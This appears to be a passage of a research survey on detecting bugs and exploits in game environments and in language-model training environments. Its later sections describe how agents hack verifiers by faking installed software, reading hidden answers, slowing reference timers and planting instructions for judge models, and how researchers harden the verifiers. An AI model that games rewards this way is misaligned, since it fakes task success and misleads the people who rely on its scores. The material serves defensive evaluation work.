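The checks can miss errors that affect both runs alike. If an engine set gravity to half its correct strength, different starting states would still lead to different end states, and the gradients could be correct for that weaker gravity. Running the same scene in two engines might expose the error, but Xiao and colleagues found such comparisons unreliable. Engines use different material models and numerical methods, so their results can differ even when neither has a bug.

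It is easier to compare a game with an earlier version of itself. *Regression Testing of Massively Multiplayer Online Role-Playing Games* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent for testing games at NetEase that get three new internal versions a day. The agent plays the new version, and the program repeats its actions in the old one until the two games diverge. The agent earns reward for finding divergences, completing the task and visiting rare states. In a trial on one task with seven bugs introduced by an update, a random agent visited the most states but was poor at finding differences between the versions.

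A divergence between versions only suggests a bug, because developers' intentional changes cause divergences too. The automatic judge in this study therefore looked mainly for crashes and games that had stopped responding to the player. A fault present in both versions causes no divergence.

Comparing runs also becomes harder when identical actions have different results. *Software Testing Beyond Closed Worlds* (Kato, Yoshida and colleagues, 2026) describes this as normal in open-world games, where physics, chance and computer-controlled characters all vary. It suggests that developers limit how often an undesirable behaviour may occur, taking its impact into account, and act when tests exceed that limit. This makes sense for human players, but it could mislead someone screening an environment for a learner, because training makes a rare event common if it earns reward. The Q\*bert bug described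 earlier appeared in only a minority of evaluation games, but it was worth hundreds of thousands of points.

### Detectors that learn, and people who look

A learned *anomaly detector* trains on ordinary play and flags whatever looks different. *Learning to Identify Perceptual Bugs in 3D Video Games* (2022) trained such models on an exploring agent's experience, and they caught some visual faults that are hard to describe in rules. But a detector like this may also flag a room just because the agent has never entered it, and it can miss a fault that was present throughout training because the fault looks normal.

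Other detectors learn from labelled examples of bugs. Rifaat, Morosov and Zaman (2026), in *Multi-Label Perceptual Bug Detection in Video Games using Deep Learning*, trained one on clips from three games into which they had inserted five kinds of visual bug. It scored 85.78 percent on F1, which combines *recall*, the share of bugs caught, with *precision*, the share of alarms that are real. The test clips contained the same five kinds of bug in the same three games, so the score does not measure how well the detector would handle a bug that nobody had foreseen.

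Images alone may not be enough to identify a bug. *Open-Ended Video Game Glitch Detection with Agentic Reasoning and Temporal Grounding* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flying boat, which is a physics failure in one game and normal in another. Its system therefore weighs the possibility of a glitch against plausible in-game explanations. This comparison, together with a running summary of the scene, raised the average F1 score of six openly available models from 14 to 36 percent.

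In *RefGlitch-Bench*, Yu, Wiens and colleagues (2026) gave models a clean frame from the same video to compare with the suspicious one. Recall, the share of faults caught, rose from 34 to 64 percent for GPT-5 (now superseded), with almost no loss of precision. Gemini 3 Flash's recall rose from 61 to 98 percent, but its precision fell from 70 to 58 percent because it now mistook many harmless differences for faults. The researchers had picked the clean frames by hand, and both models caught fewer faults when software picked them.

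*Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting physics failures on 500 faulty and 500 normal clips, mostly from YouTube. Objects that hovered, rose or fell too late accounted for 40 percent of the faults. The most accurate method classified 69.2 percent of the clips correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. One detector developed for surveillance video caught 96.8 percent of the faults but also flagged about 83 percent of the normal clips.

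The same study also tested whether models could identify the physical rule that a clip broke. When the researchers let Gemini reason freely, its accuracy was 89.5 percent and its precision 100 percent, so how they put the question mattered a great deal.

People often make the final judgment, and they miss bugs too. Li and colleagues surveyed 32 software developers, and 84 percent relied on visual inspection at least sometimes. Respondents rated its effectiveness at only 3.1 out of 5, and 88 percent said physics failures are hard to notice with the naked eye. Most had no more than two years' experience and few knew physics engines well, so specialists might do better. But even experts have limited time, and searches like RAID also depend on developers to decide which of the strategies found are exploits.

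### A thousand false alarms

Faults are usually much rarer in a search than in a test set. Suppose that agents visit one million states, of which 20 are faulty. A detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the rest. Then

false alarms = 999,980 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of alarms that are real = 20 / 1,020 ≈ 2%

At half a minute per alarm, a reviewer would spend eight and a half hours finding the 20 faults.

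This imaginary detector is far better than those Li and colleagues compared. About 72 percent of the alarms from their most accurate detector were real, but half of the clips it was tested on were faulty. Its scores imply that it wrongly flagged 119 of the 500 normal clips, or 24 percent. At that rate, it would raise about 238,000 false alarms over the million states and catch 12 of the 20 faults.

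Even Gemini's perfect precision is hard to generalize, because a detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of normal cases still has a 61 percent chance of flagging none in a sample of 500. A tester needs many thousands of normal examples to measure error rates this low.

Grouping the alarms by location leaves fewer to review. If the thousand false alarms come from 40 places, a reviewer can look at one example from each, but might then miss a real fault next to a harmless oddity. A second check that clears 99 percent of the false alarms and none of the real ones would leave about 10 false alarms beside the 20 faults. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two detectors that use the same image may well make the same ones.

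### When the reward itself is in doubt

A tester cannot use a proxy reward to detect that reward's own flaws. In the racing task from the previous section, circling a checkpoint earns more than racing does. The tester cannot identify this as a bug from the score alone, because a very good driver would also score high.

The tester needs a second measure that is closer than the proxy to what the designer wants, though it is usually too slow or expensive to use at every training step. It might be a person's judgement, a trial in a more accurate simulator or, for programming tasks, a comparison with a reference solution. A behaviour that does well on the proxy but badly on this measure is worth investigating. For example, Metoyer's reset button slightly raised the bonus that agents collected, but they solved far fewer puzzles.

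Checking every episode usually costs too much, so the tester can check only a sample. If one episode in 10,000 contains an exploit, a random sample of 200 has about a 2 percent chance of including it. Starting with the highest-scoring episodes works better, provided the agent has practised the exploit enough to score well. An agent that circles the checkpoint only once gains 3 points, which would hardly stand out.

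The second measure can also be flawed. In the racing task, it could be either whether the car finished or how long it took. Suppose the track also has a wall without a collision surface, and driving through it saves 20 steps but skips four checkpoints.

| Behaviour | Proxy reward | Finished? | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing as intended | 130 | Yes | 50 |
| Circling until time runs out | 180 | No | None recorded |
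| Circling 50 times, then racing | 280 | Yes | 300 |
| Driving through the wall | 118 | Yes | 30 |

Checking whether the car finished exposes only the agent that circles until the end. Finishing time exposes both circling agents, but it gives first place to the car that drives through the wall, even though the designer never wanted that behaviour. The proxy also ranks that car first if the learner uses a discount factor of 0.99, because the shortcut is then worth 90.0 and racing 84.3.

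Repairs can make this kind of agreement more likely. If a team removes every exploit that the second measure exposes, only exploits that satisfy both measures remain, and a learner that finds one will look successful.

A second measure is more useful if it uses different information from the first. In the NetHack case, the hallucinated Oracle would also have passed a second check of the displayed monster, but the dungeon level number would have revealed the exploit.

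Even a clear disagreement between the reward and a second measure doesn't prove that the agent has found an exploit. The second measure may be wrong, or the agent may have found a strategy the designer prefers to the expected one. For example, the hide-and-seek researchers presented their agents' box forts as a discovery about tool use. An oracle that flagged every unplanned strategy would have flagged both the forts and the bug that let agents push ramps through walls.

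Often the designer has no opinion about a strategy until they see it. The tester can then ask whether the designer would change the environment or the reward to prevent it. The answer depends on what the environment is for. Cutting a corner across the grass might be a welcome trick in a racing game but a serious fault in a simulator for training delivery robots.

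## How well do language-model agents find bugs in games?

The searching agents described so far have no information about how a game should behave, so they need a separate oracle to recognise a bug. A language model is trained on a lot of text about games and software, so it can often predict what should happen, for example that a locked chest will stay shut without a key. One program can then both explore a game and judge it. Developers steer such an agent with a written goal, a memory of what it has tried and sometimes a style of play, instead of a novelty bonus.

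### One cycle of the search

Jiang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *GBQA*, set out the procedure as an algorithm and tested it on 30 small games. One of these, Castle, is a text adventure with eight rooms. To leave, the player must find three fragments of a key, combine them and unlock the hall door. Suppose an agent has found two fragments:

1. The agent reads the game's description of the current state.
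2. It chooses an action, using its history, its earlier bug reports and any design documents it has. Here it tries to combine the fragments.
3. The game carries out the action, and the agent reads the result. It now holds a complete key.
4. From the earlier state, the action and the documents, the model predicts what a correct game would have done. The documents require three fragments, so the attempt should have failed.
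5. The agent compares the prediction with the result. They differ, so it treats the event as a possible bug.

The agent then tries to reproduce the fault and reports it only if its confidence is high enough. It keeps its latest steps in full, summarises older ones and writes notes for the next session. Without this memory, it kept returning to states it had already tested.

The two-fragment key is one of three confirmed bugs in Castle, which a bug count weights equally. A learner rewarded for leaving the castle would probably exploit this bug, because it could then skip the search for the last fragment. The other two bugs would help it little or not at all. One room description reveals a hidden key too early, and room descriptions omit items the player has dropped.

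### A test against professional testers

*Leveraging LLM Agents for Automated Video Game Testing* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes TITAN, an agent for testing large online role-playing games. TITAN simplifies the game's state, for example by turning exact health points into high, medium or low, and suggests about five sensible actions to the language model. It uses a record of earlier states and actions to favour things it has not tried. After 20 actions without progress, the model reviews its history and either changes its approach or flags a possible bug. TITAN also checks for crashes and unusually slow actions.

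The researchers chose 20 tasks from two commercial games, with bugs that the games' developers had already recorded. They compared TITAN with a simpler agent using the same language model, GPT-4o, and with their own version of Wuji, the tester described earlier that earns reward for finishing tasks and reaching new states. Three professional testers who were new to both games also played.

| Tester | Tasks completed | States covered | Bugs found |
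|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 95% | 73% | 15 |
| Wuji | 82% | 55% | 9 |
| Simpler language-model agent | 83% | 60% | 7 |
| Professional testers | 100% | 34% | 5 |

The bug counts are less certain than they look, because the totals change when Wang and colleagues break them down by type. The breakdown gives 7 for Wuji, 10 for the simpler agent and 3 for the people. TITAN leads with 15 in both sets of totals.

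The professional testers finished every task but saw only a third of the states, because they concentrated on completing the tasks efficiently. The result is therefore weak evidence of how they would have done if asked to hunt for bugs. In another experiment, reported in *MIMIC* (Chen, Habchi and Wei, 2025), seven experienced players each had four hours with a large dungeon game. The players ran 60 percent of the game's code, while the language-model agents ran only 30.5 percent.

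The comparison with Wuji is more informative about novelty rewards. In the first game, Wuji and TITAN each found all five crashes, and TITAN led only because it also found two bugs that made the game hang and two errors in the game's logic. In the second game, Wuji often failed to reach where the crashes occurred. But it had at most 60 minutes for each task, including training, whereas the curious agents at Electronic Arts needed about a day to cover their map.

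TITAN also found four previously unknown bugs. In one, a missing file left part of the world without collision data, so a character could pass through walls and floors. In another, the game froze if the player used an item through an on-screen button. Wuji always used the inventory menu and never triggered this bug. In a third, a task to defeat six enemies could end after five, a shortcut that a learner might well exploit.

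Wang and colleagues report a 30 percent false alarm rate for TITAN, which presumably means that 30 percent of its reports were wrong. They attribute most of these errors to the simplified description of the game's state. They also note that the agent relies partly on games following conventions the model already knows. This reliance could be a handicap in a training environment with unusual rules.

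### What design documents add

GBQA, short for Game Benchmark for Quality Assurance, allows a closer look at what an agent needs to know. Jiang and colleagues tested each model in two ways. In one, it knew only what a player would see. In the other, it also had the game's design documents and source code. The best model was Claude Opus 4.6 (since superseded) in its reasoning mode, which found these shares of the 124 known bugs:

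| Steps allowed per game | Player's view only | With documents and code |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 25.0% |
| 100 | 23.4% | 34.7% |
| 200 | 29.0% | 41.1% |
| 500 | 35.5% | 48.4% |

The model found more bugs in 200 steps with access to the documents and code than in 500 steps without it. Without the documents, an agent might not recognize that making a key from two fragments is a bug. But the test does not separate the effect of the documents from that of the code, so some of the gain may have come from reading the program instead of playing the game.

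Jiang and colleagues also sorted the bugs by how hard they are to find. An easy bug is visible in a single observation, a medium one takes a short chain of actions to find, and a hard one requires connecting events that are far apart. Given documents and code, Claude Opus 4.6 found most of the easy bugs within 300 steps, but only about 30 percent of the medium ones after 500. It was still finding hard bugs when it ran out of steps. The difficulty labels are rough, since the paper counts the description that reveals the hidden key as easy in one place and medium in another.

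The list of known bugs contains only bugs that a language-model agent had already found once, so 48.4 percent probably overestimates the share of all bugs that agents find. Language-model agents built the games and inserted bugs, and a testing agent then searched each game. If the testing agent found too few bugs, the builders made the game more complex. Three professional testers reviewed the resulting 378 reports and confirmed 124.

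The testers rejected two thirds of those first reports, but the benchmark does not count false reports by the models it compares. Jiang and colleagues argue that missing a bug is worse than making a false report, which a person can filter out. This holds only while there are few enough reports for people to read.

In a small demonstration on Castle, a coding agent repaired whatever the testing agent reported. Within three sessions, the two agents had found and fixed all three known bugs, and the testing agent had checked each repair by playing. They did this without human involvement, but the game had only eight rooms and they had full access to its code.

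### Planted bugs at Riot Games

*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) tested newer models at Riot Games. Its agent, Buddy, combines a commercial language model with existing software for coding agents. Buddy plays Dogwood, an unpublished 3D role-playing game, so no model can have learned the solution from a walkthrough. It gives commands such as "talk to this character", and software inside the game works out the movements. When told only to win, Buddy can complete the main quest line, taking at least 45 minutes.

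The BugGym test contains 48 quests or groups of quests, each in a clean version and a version with one planted bug. Some bugs broke the game, such as by letting the player destroy an item that a quest required. Others were closer to specification flaws, such as directions that did not match the task, or a vital item that appeared 0.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. An agent's curiosity bonus would not distinguish wrong directions from right ones.

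The agent had each quest's starting point but not the game's code. Another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged the agent's reports using the code, the list of planted bugs and a record of the play.

| Model | Reports | Planted bugs found | Reports judged correct | Unplanted bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 43.8% | 91.7% | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 74 | 54.2% | 95.9% | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67 | 64.6% | 98.5% | 11 |
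| Gemini 4 Argon | 56 | 64.6% | 89.3% | 10 |

The two best models each found 31 of the 48 planted bugs. Running both might find more, but Maniar and Banatt do not report how many of the same bugs the two models found. The ranking is uncertain because the two best models had 45 minutes per trial and the other two had only 30.

The unplanted bugs are the more encouraging result, because the developers had not known to look for them. The high share of correct reports is also encouraging, but a model judged which reports were correct. It read saved evidence without replaying the game, and it was one of the four models being judged.

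BugGym's 64.6 percent and GBQA's 48.4 percent cannot be compared. No model was tested on both, and BugGym's models are newer. Agents in BugGym started with the quest that contained the bug, while those in GBQA had to search a whole game but had the code to help them. BugGym's designers chose the bugs, while GBQA's list came from bugs that an earlier agent had found. Luo and colleagues found in their survey that standard evaluations are better established for playing games than for testing them.

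For screening, the share of bugs missed in BugGym is more useful than the share found. The best agents missed about a third of the planted bugs, even when someone had chosen the right quest for them.

Maniar and Banatt also report that the median cost of playing Dogwood from start to finish, with the fights skipped, ranged from $0.49 with GLM 5.3 Flash to $13.60 with GPT-6 Astra. They give no costs for the BugGym trials. After a successful run, a coding agent can turn the record into a script that repeats the route without a language model. One such script finished the game in 7.6 minutes, so developers can quickly check that later changes have not blocked the route.

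### Different players from different prompts

An agent that always takes the sensible route will miss bugs elsewhere. Chen and colleagues tried to vary the agent's route by giving a language model seven personalities, including aggressive, cautious and curious. When asked to obtain a diamond in Minecraft, the aggressive agent spent 21.5 percent of its actions on combat, while the cautious one avoided fighting altogether and made torches before mining.

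In the large dungeon game, the researchers counted combinations of actions and circumstances, such as throwing a stone at a door while carrying a potion. The agents with personalities tried 0.188 percent of the 11.3 million possible combinations, a version without personalities tried 0.075 percent, and human players tried 1.646 percent. The version without personalities also lacked the long-term memory, so the personalities may not account for the whole difference between the two versions. Both versions ran nearly the same amount of code.

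Buddy accepts similar instructions. It fought the Goblin King at the end of the game when Maniar and Banatt asked for heroic conquest, and finished through diplomacy when they asked it to avoid needless conflict.

Playing styles can provide some of the variety of quality-diversity search, but without its archive. People have to name the styles in advance, and nothing in the method ensures that two prompts lead to different behaviour. Neither team counted how many extra bugs the styles uncovered. Greater variety would not be enough on its own, because Chen and colleagues found that their agent could run into a bug and keep failing at its task without recognising the cause.

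### What curiosity still offers

Curiosity-driven agents can take far more steps than language-model agents for the same money. Each action by Chen and colleagues' agents took 12.4 seconds and cost five or six cents. At that rate, 30,000 actions would take more than four days and cost at least $1,500. The Electronic Arts game-testing system described earlier performed 30,000 actions every second. A language model's action can accomplish more, since one command may send a character across the map. Prices have also fallen. Buddy's runs with Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about 0.4 cents per command, but 30,000 commands would still cost more than $100.

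Many physical bugs appear only when an agent bumps into walls and corners from every angle. When an agent is given a command such as "walk to the castle", the game's own route-finding controls the movement and tends to keep the character on the intended paths. Buddy found faults in the navigation system this way, once by getting stuck between a cart and a rock, and TITAN found the missing collision data, but both came across these bugs by chance while pursuing a goal. In the large dungeon game, Chen and colleagues' agents reached only 14 percent of the locations on the first four levels, while human players reached 47 percent.

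Language-model agents also respond too slowly for some games. Chen and colleagues consider their agent impractical for real-time play, and Wang and colleagues expect TITAN to do worse in games that demand quick reflexes. A trained policy can choose an action many times a second and practise a difficult jump until it succeeds.

There are few direct comparisons. *Towards LLM-Based Automatic Playtest* (2025) describes a language-model tester that ran more of a match-three puzzle game's code than a reinforcement-learning tester did, and also triggered crashes. The comparison between TITAN, a language-model agent, and Wuji is the closest to a test of a language model against a novelty reward, but Wuji also earns reward for finishing tasks. No published test seems to compare how many bugs a language-model agent and a purely curiosity-driven agent find on the same large map.

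### A language model that guides an explorer

*Synergizing Code Coverage and Gameplay Intent* (Mu, Yoda and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in SMART, a system for testing game updates. SMART first compares the old and new code and lists every changed line and branch (one of the paths a program can take at a decision). A language model then divides each new quest into subgoals, such as chopping a tomato and baking a pizza, and writes a rule for detecting when the agent has completed each one. The model also helps match the changed code to the subgoals during which that code could run.

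A reinforcement-learning agent then plays the game for this reward:

reward = r_sem · (1 if it has just completed the next subgoal, otherwise 0) + r_str · (number of changed lines and branches run for the first time)

The second term is a novelty bonus based on pieces of code instead of locations. The agent receives the bonus for each piece only once during all of training. It still receives rewards for subgoals in every episode, so it has a reason to finish the quest while it looks for unusual ways to do so. The language model runs before training starts, so each training step takes little compute.

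On 21 new recipes in the cooking game Overcooked, the results were:

| Reward | Changed branches run | Different states visited | Quests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing the quest | 58% | 23,171 | 65% |
| Finishing the quest, plus curiosity | 55% | 27,130 | 62% |
| Subgoals only | 61% | 23,548 | 96% |
| New code only | 28% | 13,754 | 5% |
| SMART (subgoals and new code) | 98% | 23,730 | 98% |

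The curious agent visited the most states but ran only slightly more than half of the changed branches, which supports Adaikkappan and colleagues' doubt about measuring states. A bonus for running new code did not help on its own, because the agent could not get far enough into a recipe to reach most of that code. In Minecraft, SMART ran 94 percent of the changed branches, and the curious agent ran 51 percent.

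The curious agent was a weak baseline, however, because in Overcooked it received a bonus of 0.01 for a first visit, a penalty of 0.1 for every step and a reward of 200 for finishing a quest. SMART also had an advantage because it was rewarded for what the test measured. Mu and colleagues did not count bugs, so it is unknown how many more the extra coverage would expose. Much of the code that SMART failed to run dealt with errors and strange behaviour, such as stacking ingredients in an illegal order.

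A reward written by a language model can also be misspecified. Mu and colleagues warn that the model may misunderstand the purpose of a code change and give the testing agent the wrong goal. Even with correct subgoals, a badly balanced reward could teach the agent to collect many bonuses for running easily reached code and neglect the quest it was meant to check.

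## How are the training environments of language models searched for exploits?

Developers train language models on tasks such as fixing code or configuring a server. The model works as an agent, running commands and editing files, and when it finishes, a program calculates its reward.

### The parts of a task

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) divides a task into an instruction in ordinary language, a *verifier* and a reference solution. The verifier consists of the test scripts and other files that set the reward. The agent has a workspace, usually an isolated container with the files and programs it needs. A verifier is hackable if an agent can earn full reward without carrying out the instruction.

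One of their tasks is to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. Agents passed the verifier without setting one up by faking the driver's installation, faking the running display process, or replacing the program that reports the resolutions. These exploits are independent, so blocking one leaves the other two open.

Many coding tasks come from real software projects. The workspace holds the project as it stood before a bug was fixed, and the instruction is the bug report. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that the reward depends on hidden tests, which fail on the original code and pass after a correct repair. Task builders usually copy the whole project and revert it to the earlier version. If they do this carelessly, the workspace still contains the later history, including the real fix.

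*Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early training run in which agents used exposed solutions in 12.33 percent of their attempts on one set of coding tasks. Those attempts made up 42.84 percent of the ones that earned reward, so a large part of what training reinforced was copying.

### Kinds of exploit

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, published 3,632 recorded exploits of command-line tasks. The largest categories, which overlap, are:

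| Kind of exploit | Recorded attempts |
|---|---|
| A solution that passes the tests but does no real work | 2,243 |
| Invented output | 1,071 |
| Meeting the wording of a requirement but not its purpose | 849 |
| Reading the verifier or the answers | 529 |
| Replacing programs or libraries on the system | 428 |

The first three are mostly specification flaws, since the tests check less than the instruction asks. The last two depend on how well the environment keeps the agent away from the verifier.

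Poor separation tends to do more damage. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a coding agent that reads a benchmark's code, lists possible flaws and then constructs a working exploit. It found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving a task. The flaws fall into eight classes:

- The agent and the verifier share an environment.
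- The agent can reach the answers.
- The verifier runs code or data that the agent controls.
- A judging model follows instructions hidden in an answer.
- The verifier matches text too loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The verifier trusts output that the agent can alter.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.

Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Counting flaws is therefore a poor way to measure the danger, because one flaw in shared testing code can make thousands of tasks exploitable.

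Reading an environment's code can reveal what makes an exploit possible, but finding out whether the exploit affected the reward requires a detailed record of the run. *BenchShield* (2026) found reward hacking in 314 of 456 recorded attempts. The agents usually did some legitimate work first, so checking the starting state or the final answer would have missed the exploit.

An agent can also pass a weak verifier through an honest mistake. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) distinguishes these unearned passes from reward hacking. The distinction matters for judging an agent's conduct, but less for screening environments, because training would reinforce the wrong answer either way.

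### Attack, patch and validation

To find out how common hackable tasks are, Zhong and colleagues told three language models to pass the verifiers of 1,968 command-line tasks without solving the tasks. The models could not read the verifiers but succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 percent. Another model judged which passes were exploits, and the researchers found no false positives when they checked the first 49 tasks by hand.

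The exact share of hackable tasks is uncertain. The total counts 108 tasks twice because some source collections overlap. A later paper by largely the same researchers reports 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, with the same number of recorded exploits. The increase is entirely in the Terminal Bench family of benchmarks, where the count rose from 85 to 171.

The researchers then built the *hacker-fixer loop*, which uses three language-model agents. A *solver* first attempts the original task up to four times, and the researchers drop any task it cannot solve. Each round then has three phases:

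1. Attack: the hack agent tries to earn full reward without solving the task. It has three attempts, and after a failure it sees a summary of what it tried. If all three fail, the loop ends.
2. Patch: a *fixer* studies the successful exploit and edits the verifier or the workspace to block it. It cannot change the instruction. If it decides that the hack agent really solved the task, it leaves the verifier alone.
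3. Validation: the solver attempts the task with the patched verifier. If it passes, the loop keeps the patch. If it fails, the loop discards the patch, and the fixer tries again with a record of the failure.

The loop runs for at most ten such rounds per task.

The solver checks that a patched verifier still accepts legitimate solutions, since a verifier could block every attack by rejecting everything. Zhong and colleagues showed by accident why this check is needed on KernelBench, where agents write fast programs for graphics processors. To save time, they validated patches with the reference solution instead of a solver. The final verifier blocked every test attack, but it also rejected every legitimate solution from two strong models. The patches had disabled a standard way of submitting custom code, and the validation missed this because the reference solution did not use it.

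The researchers then showed the fixer one of the rejected solutions and had it relax the checks that had rejected it. After this change, the final verifier accepted at least as many legitimate solutions as the original, and the attacks still failed. But the verifier from the fifth round had looked secure mainly because it rejected everything, and when the researchers relaxed the same checks in it, the success rate of one model's attacks rose from 0 to 61 percent.

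### Reading the verifier and sharing repairs

Zhong and colleagues let their hack agent read the verifier, which a learner normally cannot do. This helps a weaker model find flaws that a stronger one might find without help. KernelBench, for example, calculates a program's speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the submission's. An agent that had read this formula slowed down the reference instead of writing a faster program, and the verifier reported a speed-up of more than 90,000 times. None of 49 attempts by agents that could not see the verifier found this exploit. The researchers recommend hiding the verifier again in the last rounds to check that it resists an attacker in the learner's position.

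Fixers can also share repairs. All the KernelBench tasks use the same testing code, so a flaw in the timer, for instance, affects them all. A fixer that finds a general repair adds it to a common store, and the other tasks adopt it before their next attack. Each task must run its own attack between adoptions, since otherwise it could stop contributing exploits. The final verifier for the first KernelBench task contained repairs from 13 other tasks and none from its own fixer.

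The researchers tested the repaired verifiers against stronger models than Gemini 3 Flash, which had done the hardening:

| Test | KernelBench, before and after | Terminal Bench, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Known exploits, carried out by Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.7's own attacks | 61% → 0% | Not reported |
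| Legitimate attempts accepted, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

The KernelBench figures come from one task and include the relaxed checks. Since all the tasks share a verifier, the result should apply to the others. Terminal Bench is a harder test of the method because its 77 tasks check very different things, so fewer repairs carry over from one task to another. One known exploit still worked in 73 percent of attempts, down from 87 percent.

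Even with a solver in the loop, the Terminal Bench patches rejected some valid solutions. In one debugging task, the fixer added a comparison with a reference calculation to catch agents that faked success, but this also rejected solutions that legitimately changed what the program optimised. For some tasks, no patch to the verifier can help. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as ordinary deletion.

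### Moving the verifier out of reach

In October 2026, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues developed the method further in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. Before any attack, their system moves the verifier into a separate container and copies over only the files it needs to judge. This list of files can also be repaired, because including too many lets the agent send altered tests or programs along with its answer.

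Each patch must then pass three checks. A reviewer looks for changes to the meaning of the task, a replay confirms that known legitimate solutions still pass, and a solver attempts the task from scratch. The replay and the solver catch different mistakes. In one case, a patch accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the solver's attempt failed because it needed a file that the new list left out.

The researchers used GPT-5.6-Luna to harden 102 Terminal Bench tasks and then attacked them with stronger models. The results for Claude Opus 5 were:

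| State of the tasks | Legitimate attempts that pass | Attacker's own exploits | Known exploits | Attacks after reading the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separate verifier | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Separate verifier and up to 15 rounds of repair | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separating the agent from the verifier was enough to stop most of the known exploits. When the researchers ran the loop without this separation, known exploits still succeeded in 82 percent of attempts. Wang, Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with BenchJack. Their patches blocked the original exploits, but new attacks soon got around the patches where the agent and the verifier ran in the same process. On four better-designed benchmarks, repeated rounds of patching brought the share of hackable tasks below 10 percent.

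The last column of the table shows how many flaws remained. A learner usually cannot read the verifier, so the 12.1 percent figure describes its situation better than the 63.1 percent figure. But the attackers had only three attempts per task, while a learner may have thousands and gets better at whatever earns reward.

The method also worked less well on SETA, a collection of tasks generated automatically for training. The success rate of Claude Opus 5's own exploits fell from 90.1 to 35.1 percent, but at least one of three attacks still succeeded on half the tasks.

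### Checking exploits by running them

Both versions of the loop rely on a language model to judge whether a pass was an exploit. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Shreshth Rajan compares a suspect repair with the project's real fix by running both on the same inputs. A repair counts as an exploit only if it passes the tests and behaves differently from the real fix.

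Rajan attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits for 22.4 percent of them. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8 percent over three runs, which together found exploits for 35 of the 49 tasks. An environment's measured hackability therefore depends heavily on the attacker and on how many times it tries.

These attackers saw the first 30 lines of the real fix and were told to do something else. When Rajan withheld those lines from Sonnet 5.5, the rate fell to 32 percent, and 28 of the 91 patches that passed were the real fix rather than exploits. For a small bug, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the correct one. An audit that counted every passing patch as an exploit would report too many exploits.

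The comparison also has a weakness, since a different repair can still be correct if the bug report leaves some behaviour open. When only differences on inputs that the report describes are counted, the figures drop to 8.2 percent for Sonnet 4 and 21.8 percent for Sonnet 5.5.

Repairs to the tests need to be checked just as carefully. Of 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the real fix. In one run, the judging model classified seven of eight hackable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one.

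Rajan also examined solutions that developers had already used for training. A public collection of 5,016 attempts contained only solutions that had passed their tests, so the tests had acted as the reward. He ran 873 of the solutions that differed from the real fix in their text:

- 530 behaved differently from the real fix on some input.
- 169 did so on a case that the bug report describes.
- 60, or 6.9 percent of the 873, were wrong according to a model that reviewed those 169.

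One of the 60 recognised the random numbers used in the tests and returned stored answers. Others were ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. A second model also classified 56 of the 60 as wrong, along with 32 others. No person labelled the cases, and they came from only 12 of the collection's 123 software projects, so the rate for the whole collection could differ.

Careful human repair does not remove every flaw. Engineers spent 404 hours repairing or retiring tasks before SWE-bench Pro V2 was released, but a single round of attacks still found exploits in 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

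Scientific tasks were harder to exploit. Rajan gave an agent up to an hour on each task in Terminal-Bench-Science, where verifiers check results such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. The agent had to try at least three kinds of attack, without reading the tests or tampering with the grading. It passed none of the 61 tasks it finished.

Rajan found flaws in some verifiers with a much simpler method, corrupting correct results in known ways, such as scaling the numbers or shuffling the rows, and sending them to the verifier. Five of 40 verifiers accepted a result that was clearly wrong. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it accepted tables with their main results missing. The attacking agent had finished four of these five tasks without finding an exploit. An environment can therefore pass a search for shortcuts that earn reward and still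 fail a test of what its verifier accepts.

### Asking the model to label its exploits

A simpler proposal is to search for exploits with reinforcement learning itself. Developers first train a model with a prompt that tells it to look for unintended exploits and to write "CHEAT" with an explanation before using any it finds. Exploits that increase reward become more common, as they do in ordinary training, but here the model labels them. Developers search the transcripts for the label, check each claim, fix the environment and continue training. When no new exploits appear, they train the model they intend to use with an ordinary prompt.

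The developers can also give extra reward for real exploits and a small penalty for false claims. Unless they repair the environment between rounds, the model would probably settle on the first exploit that earns a high reward, as the ice hockey agents did. The proposer had barely tested the method and reported success in only one environment.

The label partly replaces a test oracle. Bercovich and colleagues found that a judging model caught 82 percent of exploits when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 44 percent when it saw only the agent's actions and their results. In both cases, the threshold was one that wrongly flagged 5 percent of legitimate attempts.

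However, a model can label only the exploits that it recognises. It may earn reward by flattering a user without ever reasoning that flattery increases reward, and it would not identify a habit it had before training as a discovery.

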